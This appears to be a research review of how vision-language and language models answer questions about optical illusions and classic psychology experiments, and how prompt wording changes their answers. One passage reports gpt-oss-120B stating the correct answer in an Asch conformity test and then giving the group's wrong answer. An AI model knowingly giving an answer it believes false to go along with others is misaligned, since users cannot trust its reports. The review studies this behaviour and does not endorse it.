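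The small Qwen models may have improved for yet another reason. In the main test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both forms of the question, "same?" and "different?", for 46.82% of the images, and the scoring counts every such pair as wrong. An instruction to consider both hypotheses could raise the score by making the answers more consistent, even if the model compares the shapes no differently. The model's average on the size illusions rose from 14.5% to 34.3%, a large improvement but still below what a model would score by always answering "same".

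### Prompts written to defeat the illusion

The DataCV Challenge (2026) turned this problem into a competition. Entrants had to make models more robust to illusions without training or fine-tuning them. One of the two tracks was based on VI-Probe.

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, wrote a separate prompt for each type of illusion. Their Müller-Lyer prompt combines the two opposite hints. It names the illusion, which encourages recall, and tells the model to compare only the line segments, which encourages looking. It then adds, "Only answer NOT EQUAL if the difference is truly dramatic; otherwise answer EQUAL." Making EQUAL the default answer protects the model's score on genuine illusions but may cause it to miss small real differences.

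With Claude Opus 4.6, the complete system was right on 98.57% of originals and 82.38% of inverted images, an average of 90.48%. A fixed answer cannot produce such a score, so the system did distinguish the two kinds of image. How much the prompts contributed is unclear, because Zha and colleagues also altered the picture for most types of illusion, for instance by adding reference lines or isolating the shapes to be compared. They also introduced the final prompts together with a vote among several answers, and the two changes raised the average from 73.10% to 90.48%. In a preliminary test on a small sample, a vote among five answers scored 3.4 points higher than a single answer.

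Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shortcuts*, used only instructions. They told the model not to estimate lengths or angles, to separate the target shapes from the background and to question its first judgement. The model scored 70.48% on original images and 67.62% on inverted ones. The average of 69% is also higher than it could get by always giving the same answer, but Guo and colleagues give no score for the same model without the instructions, so the size of the instructions' effect is unknown.

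Changing the instructions does not always help. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, tried several prompts with models from Google's Gemini Flash family. Without image tools, the models were nearly perfect on the original images and well below chance on the modified ones under every prompt. With drawing tools, the model often still reported that a visibly curved line was straight, even after placing a perfectly straight reference line next to it.

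Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested both kinds of hint on the same five models. The seven kinds of picture included dogs with five legs, Adidas logos with four stripes, and illusions in original and modified form. On the illusions, the models again averaged close to 50%, scoring 78.02% on the originals and 23.74% on the modified versions. Claude Sonnet 3.7, however, did better on the modified ones.

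The models' average accuracy across all seven kinds of picture was 17.05%. It fell by 4.49 points when the researchers wrote the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion", and rose by 1.87 points when they told the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge. These averages mostly reflect counting tasks, so they do not show the effect on illusions alone. Both changes are far smaller than GPT-5's swing in VI-Probe. Vo and colleagues also tried a follow-up message that only asked the models to double-check their answers, with no information about the test. It raised accuracy by 2.70 points, slightly more than the warning about prior knowledge did.

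## Eight levels of information about the same 25 illusions

Ullman's question, "Which is longer", can refer to how two lines look or to their real lengths, and VI-Probe's system prompt blurred the same distinction. In an experiment from October 2026, Watanabe asked the two questions separately and varied the information about the picture in the prompt. Two current models rarely gave the illusion answer when asked about physical facts, but usually gave it when asked about appearance, even after the prompt had stated the truth.

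### The 300 drawings

Watanabe wrote a program that draws 25 classical illusions. Eleven are geometric, such as the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. The others involve lightness, colour, depth, apparent motion in a still picture, or perceived contours that are not in the drawing.

Each illusion has three versions. The normal version is the familiar figure. In the reversed version, the inducing elements (the parts that cause the illusion) favour the opposite answer. If the arrowheads make the top line look longer in the normal version, they make the bottom line look longer in the reversed one. The control version has no inducing elements, so it looks the way it is. Watanabe drew every version four times, varying colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images.

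Reversal works this way for the 13 "two-sided" illusions, where the model compares two things. The other 12 come with a yes-or-no question, such as whether some lines look parallel. For these, the reversed version is another form of the illusion with the same expected answer.

For 11 of the two-sided illusions, half of the control images contain a real 10% difference, such as one line being longer than the other. These images test whether a model can detect a difference of that size.

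### The instruction ladder

Watanabe calls the series of prompts an "instruction ladder" and numbers its levels from −1 to 6. Level 0 is the blind prompt. The table shows the prompts for Müller-Lyer drawings with one line above the other.

| Level | Question | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| −1, false fact | Which line looks longer? | "In fact, the bottom line is slightly longer than the other. Even so, ..." |
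| 0, neutral | Which line looks longer? | Nothing |
| 1, warning | Which line looks longer? | A warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2, physical fact | Which line is actually longer? | Nothing |
| 3, illusion | Which line looks longer? | The information that this is an illusion |
| 4, kind | Which line looks longer? | The kind of illusion: "an illusion of length" |
| 5, name | Which line looks longer? | The name of the illusion |
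| 6, truth | Which line looks longer? | "The two lines are the same length. Even so, ..." |

Every prompt ended with the permitted answers: top, bottom or same. Comparing level 0 with level 2 shows the effect of changing the question, and comparing it with levels 3 to 5 shows the effect of identifying the figure.

Watanabe tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking (reasoning the model writes out before its answer) off and on. With thinking on, using it was up to the model. Haiku used it in 99% of those answers and Sonnet in 31%. The four combinations of model and setting produced 460,800 answers.

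### Measuring direction with *D* and stimulus effect with Δ

The simplest measure is the share of illusion answers on the normal and reversed images together, but it can be misleading. For example, a hypothetical model that always answers "top" might give 100 answers to normal drawings, in which the top line looks longer to people, and 100 to reversed drawings, in which the bottom line does. All of the first 100 answers would match the illusion and none of the second 100 would. The share of illusion answers would be 50%, which looks like moderate susceptibility even though the model ignored the pictures.

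For the two-sided illusions, Watanabe therefore leaves out the "same" answers and calculates how many of the rest name the illusion side:

*D* = *n*(illusion side) / (*n*(illusion side) + *n*(other side))

The model that always answers "top" gets *D* = 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, which means that its answers favor neither the illusion side nor the other side. Suppose a second model answers "same" 120 times, names the illusion side 72 times and names the other side 8 times. Its share of illusion answers is only 36%, but its *D* is 72/80 = 0.9, because when it names a side, it nearly always names the illusion side. A *D* well below 0.5 means that the inducing elements shift the model's answers in the opposite direction from people's.

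*D* does not show how often a model names a side, so a high value can rest on very few answers.

Yes-or-no illusions have no second side, so Watanabe compares them with their control images:

Δ = share of illusion answers on illusion images − share of the same answer on control images

The Kanizsa figure consists of notched discs that suggest a triangle with no drawn outline. A model that reports a triangle in 95% of its answers to the illusion and 94% of its answers to the control gets Δ = 0.01, so its answer hardly depends on the illusion. Δ cannot rise above zero when a model gives the illusion answer to every control image, even if the model does respond to the illusion.

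Watanabe calls an illusion "stimulus-driven" at a given level if the 95% confidence interval for *D* lies above 0.5 and at least a tenth of the answers name a side, or if the interval for Δ lies above zero. In each setting and at each level, the result is based on 384 answers about only eight drawings, so it is weaker evidence about other drawings of the same illusion than 384 answers about different drawings would be.

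### Answers about physical facts and about appearance

| Setting | Illusion answers, physical question (level 2) | Illusion answers, truth stated (level 6) | Mean *D*, truth stated | Stimulus-driven illusions, truth stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.004 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
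| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.006 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Changing "looks longer" to "is actually longer" in the question almost eliminated the illusion answers. Watanabe takes this as a sign that the models can see the physical facts and report them when asked. The results for control images with a real 10% difference partly support this. Haiku without thinking picked the larger side in 77% of its answers to the neutral question, and the other three settings did so in 99% or 100%.

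However, the compared parts really differ only in control images, which have no arrowheads or surrounding circles. In the two-sided illusions that compare sizes or shades, the parts are always equal. A model that recognises the figure and gives the textbook answer, "same", would therefore do as well on the physical question as one that compares the parts accurately. VI-Probe showed that some models keep giving the textbook answer when the parts of a familiar figure really differ.

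On the appearance question, calling the picture an illusion, stating its kind or giving its name in the prompt did not reduce the share of illusion answers. The share was still between 0.71 and 0.89 after the prompt stated the truth. This is the pattern expected of informed people.

The warning at level 1 was the only addition that reduced illusion answers to the appearance question, especially with thinking on. It may have led the models to treat the question as one about physical facts. Sonnet's *D* at this level supports this interpretation, since with thinking allowed it was 0.93 in the answers where Sonnet used thinking and 0.86 in the others. When Sonnet named a side, it still followed the inducing elements, so the warning seems to have produced more "same" answers without changing the direction of the rest.

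The answers at level 6 are harder to interpret because the words "Even so" suggest that the appearance differs from the fact just stated, which encourages the model to name a side. For example, in the Jastrow figure, one of two identical curved shapes looks larger. Haiku with thinking never named a side in response to the neutral question. When the prompt stated the truth, Haiku sometimes named one, but its choice was close to random (*D* = 0.54). A researcher could separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of stating the truth by stating the truth and then asking the plain question without "Even so". This problem doesn't affect the finding about naming the illusion, because the phrase appears only at levels −1 and 6.

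The invitation affects *D* less, because naming a side at random does not raise it. For Sonnet with thinking, *D* was 0.81 at the neutral level (95% interval 0.64 to 0.94) and 0.85 after the truth (0.74 to 0.96). Sonnet's stimulus effect was smaller for the yes-or-no illusions, with a Δ of 0.33 after the truth (0.08 to 0.57).

Haiku without thinking had a mean *D* close to 0.5 because large effects in opposite directions averaged out. After it was told the truth, its *D* was 0.99 for the Shepard tables, two identical table tops drawn at different angles, and 0.01 for colour contrast, in which a surrounding colour changes how a patch looks. The surrounding colour shifted its answers in the opposite direction from people's.

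Twelve illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and checker-shadow figures, were stimulus-driven in all three of the other settings. The Jastrow figure and the vertical-horizontal illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than an equal horizontal one, were not stimulus-driven in any setting.

### The effect of a false statement

At level −1, the prompt falsely states that one side is larger. On illusion images, this is always the side that the illusion makes look smaller. The models still chose the side that the illusion makes look larger in 81% to 87% of the answers that named a side.

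Haiku without thinking may have given illusion answers because of the prompt's wording, so this does not show that the illusion prevailed over the statement. On the control images, where the false side was random, Haiku named the side that the prompt had *not* mentioned in 69% of such answers. It apparently took "Even so" to mean that the appearance must contradict the statement. On illusion images, the unmentioned side is the illusion side, so the same interpretation would produce illusion answers even if the arrowheads had no effect.

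Sonnet's result is more informative. On control images it usually repeated the false statement, naming the other side in only 16% of the answers that named a side. On illusion images it usually named the other side, so something in the picture changed its response. The picture may have distorted its comparison of the two lines. But Sonnet may also have recognised the figure as an illusion, in which case "Even so" would naturally introduce an appearance that contradicts the facts.

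### Five figures whose control images drew the illusion answer

In the Fraser spiral, tilted segments make a set of separate circles look like a spiral. Watanabe removed the tilt for the control image, but the models still called it a spiral. They also reported movement or shimmering in the control images for the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, two still pictures that seem to move. In every setting, the models gave the illusion answer for these three controls 94% to 100% of the time. The rate was 90% to 100% for the Kanizsa control, whose notches face outwards and suggest no triangle. Sonnet reported a triangle more often in the control than in the illusion.

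The fifth figure is the rotating snakes, a still picture of patterned rings that seem to turn. The models reported rotation in 92% to 100% of their answers about the control image, where people see none. On the illusion images, Haiku named the same direction regardless of the pattern. Sonnet with thinking named the direction people are predicted to see from the order of light and dark segments (*D* = 0.99 at the neutral level), so Watanabe counts the snakes as a failure only for Haiku.

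These answers probably come from recognising the figure. People see the Pinna-Brelstaff rings turn when they move their head towards or away from the page, but the model receives only a single still image. In a check before the main experiment, the models also identified the illusion and its "typical" answer before giving their own, according to summaries of their thinking.

In contrast, the models correctly answered "same" for most two-sided control images. This is weak evidence that recognition played no part in those illusions. A Müller-Lyer figure without arrowheads is two plain lines, which nobody would recognise as an illusion, whereas the Ouchi control still looks much like the Ouchi pattern. The models may have done better on the two-sided controls because less of the familiar figure was left.

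### Human-like distortion or learned descriptions

The models' answers about appearance might reflect something like human perception, in which the arrowheads distort the comparison of the lines. Or the models may be repeating what they have learned about how people describe such figures. Watanabe concludes that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A learned rule would also produce the results that seem to favour distortion. The drawings were new, the answers switched sides when the inducing elements did, and stating the truth did not remove those answers. But a model might have read that a line looks longer when its fins extend beyond its ends. It could then apply this rule by finding the line with such fins, whatever the drawing's colours or position. *D* rules out a fixed preference for "top", but not the use of such a rule.

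The two explanations make the same predictions for the main levels. A model with a human-like distortion names the illusion side when asked about appearance, and still does after being told the truth. A model that reports what people say does the same, because people's descriptions don't change when they learn that the lines are equal. Both models can answer "same" to the physical question from knowledge of the figure.

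A distorted comparison should also produce wrong answers to the physical question, which asks about the real lengths, unless the model corrects for it. People often made such errors in the experiment by Shinozaki and colleagues. The Claude models made far fewer, so they must have had either accurate information about the picture or knowledge of the illusion. Distortion alone therefore cannot explain all their answers. It may still play a part, since an informed person also combines a distorted appearance with knowledge of the truth.

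*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) provides evidence that models have the knowledge the second explanation requires. Chen recreated images from an experiment in which 256 people made quick choices about ten types of illusion, for example which of two red lines was longer. Chen recorded the models' own choices and asked them to estimate what percentage of adults would choose each option. The illusion effect is the error rate when the surroundings mislead minus the error rate when they help.

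| Model | Effect in its own answers, relative to people | Effect in its estimates of people's answers, relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

The models were rarely fooled but could estimate how often people would be. A question about how a figure looks may lead them to use that knowledge. Text alone had this effect in one of Chen's tests, where telling Gemini to answer as a young adult raised its own illusion effect from 20% to 84% of people's. The same instruction hardly changed the answers of Opus and Sol, so models differ in how readily they switch to answering as a person would.

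The estimates also contained large errors. Gemini and Sol predicted almost no effect for the Poggendorff figure, although it misleads people strongly. In this figure, a bar hides the middle of a slanting line, and the two visible ends seem out of line with each other. These errors suggest a way to test whether a model's answers about appearance come from learned descriptions. If they do, they should be wrong on the same illusions as the model's estimates of people's answers. Neither Watanabe nor Chen ran this test.

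Chen also found an illusion effect with a different cause. Qwen2.5-VL-72B showed a Müller-Lyer effect 99% as large as people's. But only fins that extended beyond the line misled it, whereas people are also misled by fins that fold back over the line. When asked for lengths in pixels, the model added about half a pixel for every pixel of outward fin, apparently counting part of the fins as line. Such a model could get a high *D* from a measuring error that resembles neither human perception nor a textbook description.

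Some networks develop illusion-like processing without learning from text. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) studied networks that remove noise from images, including some trained only on pictures of churches, bedrooms or faces. It used illusions in which two areas of the same colour look different because of their surroundings. In the middle of the main network, the two areas produced different activity. Switching off the 140 channels most sensitive to the illusion reduced this difference by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for random sets of the same size. But inserting the illusion-related activity into the processing of another picture did not measurably change the output. These results make human-like distortion more plausible in principle, but they do not show that anything similar affects a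 vision-language model's answers.

### An illusion that models cannot name

Models have less to recall about a figure without well-known explanations. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a picture with a short slanting line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Four models each tried 20 times to name the illusion, and none succeeded.

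The researchers asked 131 people and five models which dot the line would hit. People's average answer was 4.65, counting from the top, and only six people answered correctly. The models' averages ranged from 4.30 to 8.03, so all five erred in the same direction as people. Recalling this particular figure probably doesn't explain the models' answers.

Part of the models' error may come from a preference for mid-range numbers. The researchers also asked for the dot's position counted from the bottom, and two answers that refer to the same dot must add up to 12. People averaged 4.65 from the top and 6.36 from the bottom, a total of 11.01. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.30 and 3.97, a total of 8.27, so it was not consistently picking one dot. Gemini 3.5 Flash was more consistent, with a total of 12.08.

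In a further test, the researchers added different sentences to the prompt for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and asked each version 20 times.

| Addition to the prompt | Mean answer, counted from the top (correct: 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.45 |
| The name "Watanabe Illusion" | 5.35 |
| The information that the image contains a visual illusion | 5.35 |
| An instruction to ignore prior knowledge | 5.20 |
| A request to describe the slope first | 5.10 |
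| A hint that such lines usually hit a dot near the top | 4.20 |
| The correct answer | 1.35 |

Naming the illusion had no effect here or on the instruction ladder, but probably for different reasons. An obscure figure's name gives the model no information, while a famous figure's name may add nothing to what the model has already recognised. Stating the truth had a large effect here, where the question was a physical one about where the line would go and the prompt supplied the answer. By contrast, telling the model that two lines are the same length does not answer a question about which one looks longer.

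Watanabe and colleagues also examined Qwen's internal processing. A simple statistical model could predict the line's angle to within 2.4 degrees on average from the output of the part that handles the image. In the middle layers of the language part, "1" was the most likely digit, but "5" overtook it in the later layers. The researchers suggest that the model has accurate information about the line but overwrites it with the kind of report people give, learned from human descriptions in general. Such a bias would not depend on recognising the figure. However, the correct answer was always 1, so that digit may have led in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the picture. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with the correct dot in the middle of the column.

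### Why the word "illusion" misled models in Ullman's experiment

Ullman found that calling a picture an illusion greatly reduced leading models' scores, but on the instruction ladder the same information did not reduce illusion answers. The pictures, questions and scoring differed, so the two results are compatible.

Ullman's hint was false for his counterparts and control images, so a model that accepted it and called the unequal lines equal was wrong. Watanabe's illusion images contain real illusions, and the question is about how they look. A model that relies on the textbook explanation, that the lines look different but are equal, names the side that looks longer, which counts as an illusion answer. The word "illusion" can therefore encourage recall in both experiments, but it lowers the score only in Ullman's. It may also have little effect in Watanabe's if the models already recognise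 the figures at the neutral level.

The closest match to Ullman's experiment would be to tell the models, falsely, that Watanabe's control images with a real 10% difference show an illusion. Watanabe reports scores for these images only at the neutral level, but the models saw every image at all eight levels and their answers are public. Other researchers can therefore check whether the word "illusion" makes Sonnet and Haiku call unequal lines equal.

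### Missing human answers

Because Watanabe did not test people, some of the models' apparent failures are hard to interpret. Sonnet's answers to the Ponzo figure showed no consistent direction (*D* was about 0.5). The model may be insensitive to this illusion, or these particular drawings may not produce it well, as happened with the Ponzo figure of Shinozaki and colleagues. For the reversed vertical-horizontal figure, Watanabe notes that even the expected direction is uncertain.

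Both models also come from Anthropic, so their similar behaviour may reflect its training methods or data. Chen's results for Opus, Sol and Gemini show that leading models can differ considerably in how they respond to the same text about illusions.

If people answered the same eight prompts about the same drawings, researchers could measure how closely the models' behaviour, including their reaction to the wording, matches that of humans. Some people would probably take "Even so" as a hint to name a side, and some might answer "same" because of the warning, even though one line still looked longer to them. Without human answers, researchers cannot tell whether a share of 0.87 after being told the truth is higher or lower than the human rate.

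## Naming the classic psychology experiment in the prompt

Naming an illusion made little difference to the answers of Watanabe's two models, but a name can matter far more in experiments on judgement and social behaviour. Bose built PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments in text form, to test which effects depend on naming the experiment in the prompt. The name raised one model's conformity from 0% to 83.3% but did not change how much that model relied on anchors, and it had little effect on two other models.

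### The design of PsyAgentBench

The informed prompt names the experiment, and the blind prompt presents the same task as a routine exercise in perception, estimation or allocation. Bose used each prompt with both the canonical version of the experiment and a counterfactual version with invented content.

Comparing the two prompts shows whether an effect depends on the experiment's name. To test whether it depends on familiar content, we can compare the canonical version with the counterfactual one. A model that only reproduces memorized human answers to a famous question should show the effect in the canonical version but not in the counterfactual one.

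Bose also varied the persona, a sentence at the start of the system prompt that describes the model's character. The agreeable persona was "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly". The sceptical one was "independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". A third condition had no persona.

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions per experiment. Bose ran each condition with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items per seed, so most percentages are based on 120 to 160 usable answers. With 160 answers, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

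Three models took the conformity test: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, and gpt-oss-120B from OpenAI. Only gpt-oss-120B took the other four tests, so those results may not apply to other models. All three are older models with downloadable weights, and none is among the strongest models of 2026.

The published data contain 41,904 trials, including those from two further experiments that did not work. In one, a scripted participant did the model an unrequested favour and then made a demanding request. The model always complied when given the agreeable persona and almost never when given the sceptical one, whether or not it had received the favour. In the other, the model estimated how many respondents shared its preference. The respondents were repeated samples from the same model, which agree with each other far more than people do, so the comparison with human results made no sense.

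### Conformity on line judgements

Asch's participants had to say which of three lines matched a reference line, usually after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. The task is easy. In a control group of 37 people who wrote down their answers, the error rate was below 0.7%, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). The error rate was 33.3% against a majority of three actors, and individual participants made between one and 12 errors. Bose uses a human conformity rate of about 37%, while *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), another study of conformity in models, uses about 32%.

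In Bose's text version, five scripted participants write their answers into a shared transcript before the model responds. The counterfactual version replaces the lines with strings of made-up symbols. The table shows how often each model followed a wrong majority when it had no persona.

| Model | Version | Blind prompt | Informed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Canonical | 0.0% | 0.0% |
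| Llama 3.1 8B | Counterfactual | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Canonical | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Counterfactual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Canonical | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Counterfactual | 0.0% | 39.2% |

With the blind prompt, the group's answers had almost no effect on any of the three models. A general tendency to follow a wrong majority therefore cannot explain the 83.3%, because that tendency would also have appeared when the prompt didn't name the experiment.

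Misreading the lines is also unlikely to explain the conformity. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it often stated the correct answer and then gave the consensus answer instead. In one case, it wrote that it was following the consensus although the correct line was 15 units long. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but this one shows that the model had the correct length.

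Naming Asch's experiment would probably make a person who knows it less likely to conform, because they would realize that the others are actors. The model conformed only when the prompt named the experiment, which looks more like playing the part of Asch's participant than being persuaded by the group.

If the model had been reproducing the published statistic, it would have conformed about 37% of the time in the canonical version, but it conformed 83.3% of the time. In the counterfactual version it conformed 39.2% of the time (95% interval 30.9% to 48.1%), so a researcher who had run only this condition could have reported an almost perfect match with people. The canonical result and the 0% rates in the other two conditions show that the match is a coincidence.

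### Personas and familiar content

The agreeable persona made the two Llama models conform as well, at least in the canonical version. These rates are all from the informed prompt:

| Model | Canonical | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% |

The sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models. Bose cautions that the persona descriptions may work as instructions, since telling a model that it "values group harmony highly" comes close to asking it to agree with the group. The conformity rates therefore do not show how an agreeable character would behave.

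Comparing a classic experiment with a disguised version can still help separate memory from more general behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in nearly half of the trials with the original lines but hardly ever when strings of symbols replaced them, as one would expect if it was recalling a particular experiment. The two versions also differ in difficulty, since the Llama models found the symbol task harder and had error rates of up to 10% on it even without a group. But greater difficulty would normally be expected to increase conformity, not reduce it.

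In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of answers that depend on familiar wording. They changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies by altering a few letters or words. In one scenario, a person "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", which became "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94, clearly immoral, to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. In another, a closed elevator door shut out an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour. People's rating rose from −2.36 to 1.22, and the model's only from −3.47 to −3.28.

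A model can therefore still give the familiar answer after a small edit. Bose's counterfactual versions replace much more of the content, which makes them a stronger test of memory.

### Conformity without the experiment's name

Bose suggests that some of the conformity in earlier studies may have been compliance with a label. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) used no label and still found strong conformity in six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so compliance with a label cannot explain its results.

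They replaced the lines with sentences that had a missing word. In one of them, the missing word is what a student called Anna feels when she sees trigonometry problems in an exam, even after weeks of study. Each model first filled the blank 100 times in its own words, then chose 100 times from four given words, two of which were the pair under study. In the last phase, the prompt also listed answers from up to ten "other participants", who all gave whichever word of the pair the model had chosen less often on its own.

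The table shows how much more often the models chose the group's word when there were ten other participants. The alternative was always the word the model had written most often at the start.

| The group's word | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Another word the model had often written itself | 49 |
| A near-synonym it had never written | 30 |
| A word with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
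| A word with a largely different meaning | 0 |

For Anna's sentence, GPT-6 Sol preferred "dread". When five others chose "anxiety", the model's share of "anxiety" answers rose from 0% to 96%, but when they chose "excitement", it stayed at 0%.

A clearly wrong line is comparable to "excitement", so the two studies agree that models do not follow an obviously wrong majority when the prompt is blind. They also show why Bose's finding of zero conformity cannot be extended to questions with several defensible answers. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes similar results from an earlier Asch-type study by Zhu and co-workers. The prompt only asked the model to answer from its knowledge, and conformity increased with the model's uncertainty.

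Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they go along with others to be accepted. An uncertain model that adopts a plausible answer from others may be using evidence sensibly. This explanation does not fit gpt-oss-120B, which gave the group's answer after stating the correct one.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not try an informed prompt, but one could easily add Asch's name to theirs and see whether current models then accept "excitement". Their prompt is also not completely neutral, because the word "participants" suggests a study.

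### Framing

In a famous problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. In the gain version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but in the original 1981 study, 72% of people chose the certain option in the gain version and only 22% in the loss version.

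Bose measures the framing effect as the difference between these shares:

framing effect = P(certain option | gain) − P(certain option | loss)

For people, this is 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50. With the blind prompt, gpt-oss-120B chose the certain option nearly every time in both versions, and its framing effect was only 0.020. With the informed prompt, it chose the certain option in 99.4% of its answers to the gain version and 37.5% of its answers to the loss version:

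0.994 − 0.375 = 0.619

The name therefore changed the answers almost only in the loss version. Although 0.619 is fairly close to the human 0.50, the model chose the certain option much more often than people did in both versions.

A near-zero effect in the blind condition could be misleading, because a model that strongly prefers certainty may not change its choice even if the wording has a modest influence. The sceptical persona provides a partial check. With the blind prompt, it lowered the share of certain choices to about 50% in both versions, which left plenty of room for a framing effect. The effect was still only 0.037 with the disease problem, and with the invented content it was −0.144, the opposite of the human direction. The strong preference for certainty was therefore probably not hiding a human-like effect, unless the persona also changed how the model responds to wording.

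The counterfactual version replaces the disease with logistics failures. Its framing effect was 0.019 with the blind prompt and 0.787 with the informed one. Memory of the published percentages does not explain this result, because it should have produced a larger effect with the disease problem, where those percentages apply.

The difference between 0.787 and 0.619 is larger than sampling error would normally produce. But Bose used only one scenario for each version, so something particular to the logistics story may have caused the difference. The increase from 0.019 to 0.787 is better evidence, since only the label changed.

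### A learned script

The model may have learned that people in framing experiments take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a loss. It could then apply this pattern to any story once the prompt names the experiment. Bose suggests that the effect might even be larger with invented content, because the model has no remembered answer that conflicts with the pattern.

Han and colleagues studied personality and value questionnaires and found that models understood the scoring rules and could adjust their answers to reach a requested score. A model with similar knowledge of a framing experiment could produce the expected result without being susceptible to framing.

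The name could also work as a plain instruction. A model that knows nothing about Asch might still read "conformity" in "Asch conformity experiment" as a request to conform. This explanation is less convincing for framing, because the word "framing" does not indicate which programme to choose. A model that reads only the loss version has to know that people tend to gamble there.

Combining the sceptical persona with the informed prompt reversed the framing effect, to −0.319 with the disease problem and −0.456 with the logistics story. The model may have treated the expected result as something to disagree with, which would also require knowledge of that result.

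Bose did not test a wrong label, such as calling the framing task an anchoring study. If the model still showed a framing effect with a wrong label, the exact name would matter less than telling the model that the task is a psychology experiment.

A study that mentioned a psychology experiment in the prompt without naming it suggests that the exact name does matter. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, gave ten models, including gpt-oss-120B, reconstructions of 12 human experiments. In one condition, the system prompt asked the model to take part in a psychology experiment as a human participant. Another condition had no such text.

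Liu and colleagues scored each result by the estimated probability that the models and the people both showed an effect in the same direction or both showed none. The announcement lowered the average score by 0.017. Across the 45 effects, 15 scores rose by more than 0.02 and 15 fell by more than 0.02. For gpt-oss-120B, the average rose from 0.359 to 0.397, still far below the 0.848 the researchers calculated for repeating the studies with people. On the disease problem and related tasks, most combinations of model and participant description favoured the certain option under both wordings, as gpt-oss-120B did with Bose's blind prompt.

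A model might also recognise an experiment that the prompt doesn't name, but this does not necessarily make its answers more human-like. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the papers behind published experiments from the materials alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175, and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models did not match people's answers significantly better on the experiments whose titles they recalled more accurately. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was 0.108 (*p* = 0.184). This is limited evidence against the script explanation, because a model can know an experiment's result without knowing the paper's title, and many of these experiments are much less famous than Asch's.

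### Anchoring

In a typical anchoring experiment, participants first say whether an unknown quantity is above or below a given number, the anchor, and then estimate the quantity. People who saw a high anchor tend to give higher estimates. Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced an index for the size of this effect in 1995:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

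Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anchors for a river's length are 1,000 and 3,000 kilometres and the median estimates are 1,600 and 2,600. The estimates differ by 1,000 kilometres and the anchors by 2,000, so the index is 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchor had no influence, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors. Bose's figure for humans is about 0.49.

On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B's median index was exactly 0 with both prompts and all three persona settings. On questions about invented commodities with no persona, its median index was 0.951 with the blind prompt and 1.010 with the informed one. The model either gave the answer it knew or roughly repeated the anchor.

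The label did not move the model's answers to the general-knowledge questions towards the anchor, as it should have if the model had been acting out a script for anchoring experiments. It also did not move the model's estimates for the invented commodities away from the anchor, as it should have if the model had taken the words "anchoring bias" as a warning. However, the median could still be 0 if the model anchored on a minority of the questions.

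An index near 1 does not necessarily show bias, because the anchor is the only number available for an invented commodity and using it may be reasonable. Bose therefore sees the main difference from people in the model's lack of partial reliance on the anchor, which people still show when they know something about a quantity. Questions about facts that the model knows only roughly would test this better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) takes another approach, presenting the same number either as the output of a random generator or as information from a reliable source. A reasonable estimate should use the number only when it is presented as coming from the reliable source.

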